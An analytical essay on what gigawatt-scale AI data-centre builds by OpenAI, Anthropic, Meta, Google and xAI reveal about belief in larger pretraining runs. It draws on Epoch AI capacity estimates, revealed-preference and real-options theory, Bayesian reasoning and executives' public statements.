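# What gigawatt-scale AI clusters show about AI companies' belief in larger pretraining runs

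## What was built, and what the computing can be used for

A gigawatt-scale AI site is a data-centre campus of one or more buildings full of specialised chips, designed to draw about one gigawatt of electricity or more. Seattle draws about that much on average, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks these sites. In 2025 and 2026, five developers of large AI models committed to computing on this scale: OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Anthropic, the maker of Claude; Google; Meta; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now owned by SpaceX and called SpaceXAI.

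In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which many observers considered a poor return on a very large pretraining run. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data.) Many of the AI companies' commitments to buy far more computing came soon afterward. Companies rarely spend tens of billions of dollars on equipment they expect to be useless, so they probably expected to use the chips, but not necessarily for larger pretraining runs. A company with no faith in such runs could have ordered the same chips to carry out later stages of training, run experiments and answer customers' questions.

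A company could justify a gigawatt site if it believes that it needs more computing of any kind, that it needs more computing for training in particular, or that its next pretraining run should be larger than its last. GPT-4.5 cast doubt only on the belief in larger pretraining runs.

### The jobs the chips do

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. Training adjusts these weights. In pretraining, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and the software measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This repeats over trillions of words. Engineers divide the text, and usually the model too, among thousands of chips, which must combine their results before starting the next step. One slow chip can hold up all the others, so the network between them is very important. A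 coherent cluster is a group of chips joined by a network fast enough for them to work together on one training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI probably trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on a cluster of 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips.

The usual measure of a training run's size is its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The total depends on the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip, the length of the run, and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the run achieves.

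Reinforcement learning (RL) comes after pretraining. The model attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and a program or another model scores each attempt, called a rollout. Training then adjusts the weights towards what scored well. This adjustment needs closely linked chips, as pretraining does, but separate groups of chips can generate the rollouts. Each group can hold a copy of the model and work through its own tasks, provided that it receives the updated weights often enough.

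Inference is running a trained model to produce output, whether for customers or for use inside the company. The model writes one small piece of text at a time, and the chips have to read the weights from memory for each piece, so memory speed often limits the work more than arithmetic speed does. A copy of a large model occupies anything from a few chips to a few racks of them. A company can serve twice as many customers by installing twice as many copies, which don't need to communicate with each other or be near the customers. A signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo, according to Epoch AI's figures, while a model takes around ten seconds to write a thousand words. A campus on cheap land far from any city can therefore be used either to serve the public or to train models, so its location reveals little about its purpose.

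Two further uses, generating synthetic data and running internal agents, consist mostly of inference. Synthetic data is training data that a model has written or rewritten. Nobody is waiting for the output, so the operator can generate it in large batches whenever chips are free. Synthetic data also makes it harder to sort computing by purpose, because a company that uses inference to produce it may be preparing a larger pretraining run. Internal agents are models that work through long tasks for the company's own staff, such as writing, running and correcting code. They need ordinary processors to run the programs, in addition to AI chips.

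Companies also use computing for experiments, in which researchers test data mixtures, model designs and training methods in many smaller runs before training a model for release. Each run needs a coherent cluster, but a far smaller one, and dozens can proceed at once. R&D compute means all computing used to develop models: experiments, data generation, failed runs, and the final training run that produces the released model.

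Companies can, to some degree, switch most of this capacity between training and inference. Anthropic (2026), announcing a purchase of computing from Google and the chip designer Broadcom, wrote that it both trains and runs Claude on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. The type of chip is therefore not enough to tell what a company bought it for, and the network that connects the chips is more informative.

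### Gigawatts, IT power and H100-equivalents

A single site can have two sizes in gigawatts. Total facility power covers everything on the campus. IT power covers only the computing equipment and leaves out cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI's *Methodology* converts between them with a ratio, the peak power usage effectiveness or peak PUE:

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Epoch assumes that a site's total power is 1.2 times the power used by its computing equipment for companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 times for most others. A site can therefore exceed a gigawatt in total while its computing equipment uses less than a gigawatt. Abilene, OpenAI's flagship site in Texas, has eight buildings that each need about 147 megawatts (MW), or roughly 1.2 gigawatts for the campus. The computing equipment accounts for only 103 MW per building, or 824 MW across the site.

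Power alone does not measure computing, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch therefore also expresses a site's capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its speed. The H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, can perform about 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so

H100-equivalents = the site's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

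Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the Abilene site's peak speed at 2.02 × 10²¹ operations per second, or about 1,019,000 H100-equivalents. The site has about 400,000 chips, 50,000 in each building, and each chip is worth about two and a half H100s. Its peak speed is more than 250 times that of the cluster that trained GPT-4. A company with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of runs of GPT-4's size at once, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so Abilene's speed does not show that OpenAI will use it for a single run 250 times as fast.

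A count of GB200s can be misread by a factor of two, because Nvidia sells the GB200 as a board with two GPUs. heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* took "50,000 GB200" per building to mean boards and counted 800,000 GPUs at Abilene. Epoch AI says companies that use this phrase usually mean 50,000 GPUs. The site's power capacity supports Epoch's reading. A rack of 72 of these GPUs uses over 100 kilowatts, so 800,000 would need more than 1.1 gigawatts of IT power, and Abilene has 0.82.

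IT power and H100-equivalents also rank sites differently. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about a quarter more IT power than Abilene but about a fifth less computing, because its Trainium2 chips are less efficient. The H100-equivalent is also biased toward training. Epoch based it on 8-bit floating-point speed because it believes that most frontier training runs use that format, whereas inference more often uses lower-precision numbers and depends on memory. Two sites with equal H100-equivalents may therefore differ a good deal in how many customers they can serve.

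Few of these figures come directly from the companies. Where Epoch does not know the number of chips, it estimates IT power by counting cooling units and their fans in satellite photographs. About 80 per cent of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. If Epoch estimates 1,000 MW, the true value is therefore usually between about 700 and 1,400 MW.

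### Announced and operating capacity

Stargate is a $500 billion building programme involving OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counts seven sites in the United States, with over 9 gigawatts of facility power planned by 2029. In April 2026 only the Abilene site was operating. Epoch first put the operating part of the site at 0.6 gigawatts because four buildings looked finished from above, then halved the figure after Oracle wrote that 200 megawatts were in operation. A building can be finished weeks or months before its chips run.

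That correction is a reason for caution about the newest figure for Abilene, which is partly an estimate. On 10 September an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 618 MW. Epoch AI's figure of 824 MW, dated 1 November, adds the last two based on how long an earlier building took to go from the same stage to operation. The New Mexico site, the largest of the others by planned power, had no finished roofs by late June, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* places its completion at the end of 2028. OpenAI also dropped a plan to enlarge Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts and decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took up the adjoining 900 MW.

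xAI built Colossus 1, in a former appliance factory in Memphis, in 122 days in 2024. A year later, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, still called it the largest coherent cluster in full operation, leaving aside Google, which trains across several data centres. Its IT power reached about 340 MW in July 2025, dropped to 268 MW that September, when xAI was replacing some of the cooling equipment, and returned to 340 MW in November, by the estimates in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. Colossus 2, also in Memphis, grew in steps that SpaceX set out in the filing for its share listing: about 110,000 GB200 processors, then 110,000 of the newer GB300, then at least 220,000 more. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gave it 946 MW in August 2026, and the institute's latest overview has it at 1,246 MW, more than any other site Epoch AI knows of.

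Meta has two large projects. Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, consists of conventional halls, rented buildings and weatherproof tents. Epoch AI used infrared drone video from 31 August to find out which tents were working. The roof vents of four tents glowed, while those of two neighbouring tents did not. On that basis, Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* put the site at 471 MW at the start of October. The later overview gives 676 MW, the level Epoch had expected once two gas power plants were fully running at the end of November. Hyperion, in Louisiana, has no computing in operation. Meta has announced 5 gigawatts for it, but Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* finds no concrete evidence so far that this much will be built at the Louisiana site alone, and projects 1,632 MW of IT power for early 2028.

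Anthropic's largest known site is New Carlisle. In October 2025 the head of Amazon's cloud business confirmed that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running there, which matches the seven buildings that Epoch AI had counted as operational. Epoch's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* puts the site's current power at 1,037 MW. That figure includes two buildings that Epoch assumes have started up, based on how long startup usually takes after the roof is finished. Amazon's figure for the finished campus is 2.2 gigawatts, as reported in DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025), which is roughly compatible with Epoch's 1,925 MW of IT power once cooling is added. The campus is only part of Project Rainier, Amazon's programme for Anthropic, which covers three states. The programme had a million Trainium2 chips running Claude by late October 2025, according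 to Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*.

Anthropic's agreement with Google and Broadcom is harder to classify because it was announced without a site or a number of chips. The agreement is for "multiple gigawatts" of TPU capacity starting in 2027, most of it in the United States, and Google could in principle supply that capacity from many places.

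Google's own campuses in Epoch AI's data are mid-sized, at 333 MW (*Google New Albany*), 303 MW (*Google Columbus*) and 237 MW (*Google Omaha*). Microsoft's Wisconsin site has the largest planned capacity of all. It had 369 MW running in July 2026, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* projects 2,263 MW for 2028. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta is currently bigger, at 636 MW.

The table gives IT power, except where a cell says "total", which stands for total facility power.

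| Site | Planned power | Power now operating | Chips | Owner of the chips | User | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 824 MW (618 MW confirmed by Oracle) | Nvidia B200, B300 | Oracle | OpenAI | Epoch AI, 1 Nov 2026 |
| Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 MW (2028) | 0 | Nvidia (expected) | Oracle | OpenAI | Epoch AI, 31 Jul 2026 |
| Stargate Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW total (2028) | 0 | Nvidia (expected) | Oracle | OpenAI | Epoch AI, 23 Apr 2026 |
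| Stargate Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW total (2028) | 0 | Nvidia (expected) | Oracle | OpenAI | Epoch AI, 23 Apr 2026 |
| Stargate Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW total (2028) | 0 | Nvidia (expected) | Oracle | OpenAI | Epoch AI, 23 Apr 2026 |
| Stargate Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW total (2028) | 0 | Nvidia (expected) | SoftBank | OpenAI | Epoch AI, 23 Apr 2026 |
| Stargate Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 GW total | 0 | Nvidia (expected) | SoftBank | OpenAI | Epoch AI, 23 Apr 2026 |
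| Colossus 1, Tennessee | 340 MW | 340 MW | Nvidia H100, H200, B200 | SpaceXAI | Anthropic | Epoch AI, 16 Jun 2026 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,531 MW (2027) | 946 MW in August; 1,246 MW in the latest overview | Nvidia B200, B300 | SpaceXAI | Anthropic, Cursor, SpaceXAI | Epoch AI, 12 Aug 2026; Epoch AI, late 2026 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | 1,022 MW (2028) | 471 MW in October; 676 MW in the latest overview | Nvidia B300 | Meta | Meta | Epoch AI, 2 Oct 2026; Epoch AI, late 2026 |
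| Hyperion, Louisiana | 1,632 MW (2028); Meta announces 5 GW | 0 | Not named | Meta | Meta | Epoch AI, 21 Sep 2026 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,925 MW (2028) | 1,037 MW | Amazon Trainium2 | Amazon | Anthropic | Epoch AI, 19 Oct 2026 |
| Anthropic's TPU capacity, sites not named | "multiple gigawatts" from 2027 | None before 2027 | Google TPU | Not stated | Anthropic | Anthropic, 6 Apr 2026 |
| Google New Albany, Ohio | No increase stated | 333 MW | Google TPU | Google | Possibly Google DeepMind | Epoch AI, 17 Sep 2026 |
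| Google Omaha, Nebraska | 395 MW (2028) | 237 MW | Google TPU | Google | Possibly Google DeepMind | Epoch AI, 3 Sep 2026 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW (2028) | 369 MW | Nvidia B200 | Microsoft | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft | Epoch AI, 25 Jul 2026 |

Only Colossus 2 and New Carlisle have passed a gigawatt of IT power, though Abilene has passed a gigawatt of total facility power. The other gigawatt sites in the table are still plans, mostly for 2028. A finished campus may not be a single cluster, because Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they are near each other, generally within ten kilometres, and share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. Several jobs or customers may also share a site.

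### Owning a cluster and using it

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and others. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, which develop the leading models at Google and Meta, share their parent companies' enormous stocks of chips with cloud customers, advertising systems and other products. Epoch AI therefore estimates separately how much computing each developer uses. Its central estimates for the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents, were 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 615,000 for SpaceXAI. The uncertainty ranges are wide, with DeepMind's running from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

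At the end of 2025, the companies depended on their best-known campuses to different degrees. Abilene's first two buildings came to about 255,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a seventh of what OpenAI used, so most of OpenAI's work ran elsewhere. New Carlisle supplied about two-fifths of Anthropic's computing. The two Colossus sites in Memphis made up about nine-tenths of SpaceXAI's, so they were a fair guide to what the company could do with its computing.

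A cluster's users can also change after it is built. xAI built Colossus 1 to train its own Grok models, but in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to take the cluster's full capacity of over 300 MW and more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, as Quartz (2026) reported. Colossus 2 now has outside users too, including Anthropic and Cursor, which makes a programming tool. How these chips are used today depends partly on the needs of xAI's customers, whatever xAI believed about training when it ordered them. Outsiders often cannot tell who is using a site, or how much of it, because rental agreements tend to be secret, as Epoch AI acknowledges.

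The New Mexico site involves even more companies. According to Cleanview, which tracks energy and data-centre projects, Stack Infrastructure and BorderPlex Digital Assets are developing the campus, Oracle will lease the buildings for 18 years, and OpenAI is the final customer. Only OpenAI has to decide what to compute. Oracle can sign its lease without a view on pretraining, as long as it expects OpenAI or another tenant to keep paying.

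## What a large purchase can reveal about a buyer's beliefs

OpenAI's decision to take a site such as the New Mexico campus might show what it believed about pretraining. Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference. An observer infers what someone wants or believes from what that person chooses, given the alternatives and their cost.

### Choice, desire and belief

The idea of learning about buyers from their purchases comes from a 1938 paper by the economist Paul Samuelson. Economists at the time explained purchases by utility, the satisfaction a buyer gets from a good, which most of them thought nobody could measure. Samuelson complained that even the most modern analysis still showed "vestigial traces" of utility, and he tried to derive the theory of demand from purchases alone. He relied mainly on a rule of consistency, that a shopper who buys basket A when she could have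 afforded basket B should not buy B on another day when she could afford A. Later economists showed that if a shopper's purchases pass a somewhat stricter test, an observer can build a scale of preferences that fits them and use it to predict what she will buy next.

Samuelson's more radical suggestion was to define preferences as choices and leave out mental states. Economists have largely not followed him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In *Not a behaviorist*, Moscati (2019) argues that Samuelson himself had returned to a form of utility theory by mid-1938.

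The standard objection to inferring preferences from choices is that choices also depend on beliefs. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) gives the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. An observer who overlooks her mistake will conclude that she loves wasabi and wrongly expect her to eat more. Models of consumer choice usually avoid the problem by assuming that buyers know all they need to about the goods. *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (Hausman, 2000) recommends giving up the notion of revealed preference entirely, and points to games as the clearest case against it, because a player's best move depends on what she expects the others to do.

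A company could order a gigawatt site because it believes in larger pretraining runs, or only because it wants to serve more users. Assuming that the buyer is well informed, which is reasonable for groceries, doesn't help an observer find out which of these the company believes.

In December 2024, Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) argued in *Scaling Laws* against claims that scaling had ended. Scaling laws are observed patterns in how a model's error falls as its training compute grows. According to *Summary of SemiAnalysis o1 Reasoning Report* (2024), one of their arguments was that AI and cloud companies were spending more on data centres, which indicated confidence in scaling laws. But the summary also counts reasoning models, which rely heavily on reinforcement learning, as a new way of scaling. The spending could therefore reflect confidence in more training compute but not in larger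 pretraining runs.

In February 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI equal to a "country of geniuses" in a data centre might arrive in 2026 or 2027, give or take a year or two. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that anyone who believed this should be buying far more computing. Amodei answered that data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, so Anthropic had to order computing before it knew how fast its revenue would grow. Revenue had grown tenfold a year, to an annual rate of about $10 billion. If he counted on the same growth, he would order $1 trillion a year of computing for the end of 2027, and revenue of even $800 billion would then bankrupt the company. He therefore bought an amount that Anthropic could survive if growth came late. An observer who knows only the size of the order can't tell how much of it reflects his forecast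 and how much his caution.

### Seven reasons to buy

At least seven explanations fit a gigawatt-scale purchase, and they lead to different expectations about what else an observer should find.

| Explanation | Why the company buys | What should accompany the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Larger pretraining | It expects a bigger first stage of training to produce a better model | A coherent cluster as large as the company can make it; one job occupying most of it for weeks or months |
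| Reinforcement learning | It expects gains from more attempts at scored tasks | Many separate groups of chips for rollouts; a smaller linked cluster to update the weights; many ordinary processors |
| Customer demand | It expects more users than it can serve | Orders that follow sales forecasts; many independent copies of a model; use that rises and falls with customers' activity |
| Option value | It is unsure what it will need and expects to pay more later | Early purchases of land and power; equipment that suits several jobs; building in stages |
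| Fear of rivals | It thinks falling behind is worse than overspending | Orders soon after rivals' orders and of similar size; extra payments for speed |
| Impressing investors | It wants to look like a leader when it raises money | Announcements close to funding rounds; announced totals well above construction |
| Sellers' money | A supplier helps to pay | Orders that grow and shrink with the financing on offer |

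Several of these explanations can be true of the same order. Demand and larger pretraining are especially hard to separate, because a larger model needs more chips and memory to answer each question. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* argues that a flagship model needs gigawatt-scale inference, with a lot of fast memory in each tightly linked group of chips. A company might build a site to serve customers because it intends to pretrain a larger model for them to use.

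A researcher who believes in larger pretraining may be sure that the next run will reduce a model's error on test text and still doubt that anyone will pay for the result. A scaling law relates training compute to that error, and Interconnects' *Scaling realities* points out that a lower error need not mean a more useful product.

Even a buyer with no such doubts has a reason to limit the size of its runs. Amodei described the returns as logarithmic, meaning each doubling of training compute yields the same improvement. He imagined a company that spends $100 billion a year on computing and raises the share for training from 50 to 70 per cent. Moving that $20 billion to training gives the company 1.4 times the training compute, but only about half the improvement of a doubling. Amodei thought the company might do better to spend the money on serving customers or hiring engineers.

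How a company later divides its chips also doesn't reliably show what it intended when it bought them. Amodei said that companies first decide how much computing to buy, and demand then determines how much is left for training. In his example, half of $100 billion in computing serves customers and brings in $150 billion. If demand is lower than the company expected, more than half of the chips go to research. A large training share may then result from an overly optimistic sales forecast. Amodei stressed that these were not Anthropic's figures.

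A company may buy computing because it fears its rivals, without any particular theory of training. When Amodei asked whether spending $1 trillion a year on computing would bring much more than spending $300 billion, Patel answered that it would if a competitor was spending a trillion. Amodei agreed there would be some gain, but thought the competitor might go bankrupt first. He also had the impression that some companies had "not written down the spreadsheet" and were spending because it sounded cool. He was talking about competitors and offered no evidence, so his remark is weak support for the idea that they bought without a plan.

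Meta's rebuilding of its AI work in 2025 is a more concrete example. SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Patel, Nishball and colleagues work, reported that Mark Zuckerberg was typically offering researchers $200 million over four years. At the same time, he scrapped Meta's usual approach to data centres and began building GPU clusters costing billions of dollars. A buyer who hires researchers and buys chips this quickly clearly wants to catch up, but may leave the choice of training method to the new hires.

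If companies announce clusters to impress investors, we should expect them to announce more capacity than they build. Meta has announced 5 gigawatts for Hyperion, far more than Epoch AI projects for 2028. That gap is consistent with a wish to impress investors, but also with a sincere plan to keep building well beyond 2028.

Money from chip sellers matters because a company that wants to buy something must also be able to afford it. Berneman argues in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory* that beliefs and desires together are not sufficient for a choice. A company may want a site for years and be unable to afford it. If a supplier then offers to finance the chips, the company can place the order without having changed its beliefs or desires.

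### Buying now or waiting

Companies sometimes justify early purchases by saying that capacity keeps their options open. The best-known theory of investment under uncertainty (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) seems to favor waiting instead. A company that can postpone an investment holds something like a financial option, a right to buy without a duty to buy, and it gives up that option when it invests. If the future is uncertain and the company can't undo the investment, it should invest only when the expected profit also covers the value of waiting for more information. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, calculated that, under reasonable assumptions, a company should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. By that standard, anyone who commits tens of billions of dollars early must be very confident.

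The conclusion depends on two conditions: the buyer can't resell, and waiting doesn't raise the price. Abel, Dixit and colleagues (1995), in *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*, relaxed both. In their model a company should add capacity today up to the point where

N = b − γP′ + γC′

Here N is the expected value of one more unit of capacity if the company never buys or sells any later, and b is today's price. P′ is the value of being able to resell the unit, C′ is the value of being able to buy it later instead, and γ converts future money into present money. Good resale prospects raise P′, and an expected price rise lowers C′. Both reduce the return needed to justify buying now. Abel and colleagues say that scarce land, scarce permits and the arrival of rivals may make later expansion more expensive. AI companies face similar limits, since they compete for sites with large power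 supplies and have to order a year or two ahead.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a site costs $10 billion. It will be worth $16 billion if larger pretraining pays off, and $9 billion as capacity for customers if it does not. A company that gives larger pretraining only a 30 per cent chance expects the site to be worth

0.3 × $16 billion + 0.7 × $9 billion = $11.1 billion

and so expects to gain $1.1 billion by building now. If it could wait until it knew the answer and still pay $10 billion, it would build only in the good case, for an average gain of 0.3 × $6 billion, or $1.8 billion. It should then wait. But if the price rises to $13 billion in the meantime, waiting is worth only 0.3 × $3 billion, or $0.9 billion, and the company should build at once, even though it thinks larger pretraining will probably fail. If the site had no other use, the company would have to put the chance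 of success at 62.5 per cent just to break even.

The purchase is therefore much less informative if the second use is available. Abel and colleagues point out that a steelmaker wants to sell its mill when the steel market is depressed, which is when nobody will pay much for it. Data-centre owners would be in the same position if demand for AI fell generally, but not if only pretraining disappointed, because companies that serve models to customers would still want the chips. xAI, for instance, rented all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

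### How far a purchase should change an observer's mind

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the company believes ÷ probability if it does not)

"Believes" here means "believes in larger pretraining runs", and the numbers that follow are again invented. An observer might start from even odds, because GPT-4.5 had left the matter in real doubt. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, said he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models and saw this as "a big disaster".

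Let a believer build a gigawatt site with probability 0.9. A non-believer has customers, rivals and investors to think about, so let it build with probability 0.7. When the company builds, the probability that it is a believer becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.45 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 56%

The purchase has moved the observer by only six points. Now take a costly design feature, such as a network that joins every building into one cluster, and suppose that believers include it with probability 0.6 and non-believers with probability 0.2. Starting again from even odds, the observer reaches

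(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 75%

If the feature turns out to be missing, the same figures reduce the probability to 33 per cent.

The result depends mostly on how likely a non-believer would have been to make the same purchase. If that probability were 0.1 instead of 0.7, the purchase alone would raise the observer's estimate that the buyer is a believer to 90 per cent. The lower figure may once have been closer to the truth. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from zero to $100 million in 2023 and reached $9–10 billion in 2025, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview. Demand from existing customers could hardly have explained a very large order in 2023, but it is an obvious reason for one in 2026.

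Evidence therefore counts more the less likely it would be without a belief in larger pretraining. Purchases by five companies are not five times the evidence of one, because each bears on a different company's beliefs. If some of the companies built because the others were building, their orders also partly repeat the same information.

The calculation also treats a company as having a single view, but the parties who must agree to a purchase can have different reasons for it. Researchers may ask for a site because they want to try a larger run. The finance staff may approve it because customers could use the capacity if the run disappoints, and a cloud partner may build it because the rent looks safe. Details that only one group cares about can be better evidence of that group's view. For example, an expensive network between buildings probably began as a request from researchers, and a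 right to cancel or sublet probably began as a request from finance.

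## What executives said the clusters were for

Researchers at OpenAI had a say in the design of new sites. Keith Heyde, the company's director of physical infrastructure, said that his team had spent the summer with the research and software teams, turning the needs of their jobs into physical requirements for buildings. His account appears in DCD's *Building OpenAI's Stargate* (2025), a trade-press feature based on several months of interviews. Most other executives who publicly explained what their clusters were for spoke of training, customers or both. In twelve statements from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between May 2025 and July 2026, only two speakers mentioned pretraining by name, and neither gave it as the reason for building or renting a site.

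### OpenAI and Meta

Peter Hoeschele, a vice president for infrastructure at OpenAI, traced Stargate to a research paper on scaling laws from the beginning of the decade (EnergyNow, 2025). Dario Amodei helped write it at OpenAI before he left to start Anthropic. The paper measured error in predicting text, so it was about pretraining. If Hoeschele is right, a belief in larger pretraining runs helped start the project.

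DCD similarly reports that Stargate began as a thought experiment about one enormous data centre for training. OpenAI hoped to build it with Microsoft at 5 gigawatts and a cost of $100 billion, but the talks failed in 2024. Both accounts describe how the idea arose, and OpenAI could have kept the project but changed its mind about what to run there.

In 2025 Chris Malone, OpenAI's head of data centres, told DCD, "We have a very strong conviction about scaling laws," and added that OpenAI was constantly short of capacity. He said models had improved remarkably and would probably keep improving with scale, but the lack of data centres was getting in the way. He therefore seems to have meant a shortage of computing for developing models as well as for serving customers. His remark is good evidence that OpenAI's infrastructure staff believed in more training compute. It is weaker evidence that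 they believed in larger pretraining runs, because by 2025 people in the industry also used "scaling laws" for the gains from reinforcement learning.

Heyde said the best size for a training site was between 1 and 2 gigawatts, because the distances between racks become too long in larger ones. He said OpenAI was designing its own sites for 99.9 per cent availability instead of 99.999, which allows nearly nine hours of outage a year instead of about five minutes. A training run can restart from a saved copy of the weights after a power cut, whereas customers notice immediately when a service goes down, so OpenAI probably expected to use these sites mainly for training. Heyde also said that OpenAI would tolerate "a little bit of cost inefficiency" to start training sooner.

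However, the training he described was not only pretraining. He called the sites "research-enabling clusters", and said that since the arrival of reasoning models OpenAI had been improving its models in ways "slightly different than classical training", which presumably meant pretraining. Like pretraining, reinforcement learning can stop and restart, so a site with 99.9 per cent availability suits both.

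Heyde expected the customer-facing part of OpenAI's demand to grow, and his team was looking at separate sites for it, much smaller than a gigawatt. When DCD suggested that ageing training clusters could later serve customers, he agreed the idea had merit. On this account, the largest new sites are for developing models first and serving customers later. He said Abilene was an exception, because it had been designed around something else and then adapted.

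His use of the word "demand" can also mislead. The people who ask his team for computing include OpenAI's own researchers, and he spoke of customers as one part of the total. When an infrastructure executive says demand is overwhelming, some of that demand may come from colleagues who want to train models.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pointed to customer demand when he spoke to reporters at Abilene on 23 September 2025. He said the finished site would be a small fraction of what OpenAI was building, and that all of it together would not be enough "to serve even the demand of ChatGPT". *OpenAI plans to build 5 giant U.S. ‘Stargate’ datacenters* (Goldman, 2025) also reports his explanation that a financing agreement with Nvidia suited OpenAI because it could pay for chips over time, as customers used them and revenue came in. Goldman herself described Stargate as a backbone for training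 ever-larger models, but nothing she quoted from Altman that day mentions training.

Altman gave a broader purpose in *Abundant Intelligence*, an essay he published the same day. He wrote that the world needs inference compute to run models and training compute "to keep making them better and better", and he wanted a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. He suggested that ten gigawatts might let AI find a cure for cancer or work out how to tutor every student on earth, and that too little computing would force a choice between them. Both examples are mostly about running a capable model, which must first be trained. He ended by calling more computing the key to more revenue. A blog post, Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman* (2025), quoted the essay that day and asked whether Altman was a visionary, a "hype machine" or both.

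OpenAI made a different case to American policymakers that month. In an infrastructure blueprint, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that China had 33 nuclear reactors under construction while the United States had none, and repeated Altman's line that the path to the "Intelligence Age" is paved with compute, energy and human will. An official deciding about power lines has little need to distinguish pretraining from reinforcement learning, and the argument applies equally to both.

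Mark Zuckerberg's explanation of Meta's sites was just as broad. In July 2025, according to Goldman, he said Meta would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres such as Prometheus and Hyperion to create "superintelligence", a goal that does not specify a method.

By 2026 OpenAI's written explanations began with customer demand. *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age*, published on 29 April 2026, opens with growing demand from consumers, businesses, developers and governments. It then describes a cycle in which more computing produces better models, better models attract more use, and the revenue pays for more computing. OpenAI also wanted capacity that "preserves flexibility as technology and demand evolve", which fits a company that is unsure how it will divide its chips. The document also says that OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene. Altman had presented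 the same site as too small for ChatGPT's users, so an executive's explaining a site by customer demand does not rule out training there.

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, went furthest in tying construction to sales. In *Building abundant intelligence* (31 July 2026), she wrote that OpenAI aimed to deploy the right capacity at the right time "against credible demand". She said its investment decisions drew on growth in users and workloads, business commitments, API use, utilisation, revenue, and progress in the models' capability and efficiency. Of these, only progress in the models concerns research. Friar also came closer than any of her colleagues to mentioning larger models, writing that OpenAI's goal was "not simply more compute, bigger models, or lower token prices". That wording does not rule out bigger models as a means to the goal. But she was writing largely about what customers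 get for their money, and the essay appeared the day after OpenAI cut the price of one model by 80 per cent.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's executives have described in more detail how a company divides its computing. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 13 February 2026 (Fortune, 2026) that a company could not use all its computing for training, because without revenue it could not raise money or buy next year's chips. It also could not use all of it to serve customers, because it would fall behind its rivals and lose those customers. He said every company therefore ends up somewhere in between, and he used half and half as a round number.

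He added that the business is profitable if the share of computing that goes to training is smaller than the gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying for the inference that earned it. The condition follows from simple algebra. If C is the yearly bill for computing, t the share used for training and g the gross margin, and if computing is the only cost, then

profit = C × ((1 − t) ÷ (1 − g) − 1)

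This is positive whenever t is less than g. In Amodei's example of a $100 billion bill split evenly, revenue is three times the cost of inference, so g is two thirds and the profit is $50 billion.

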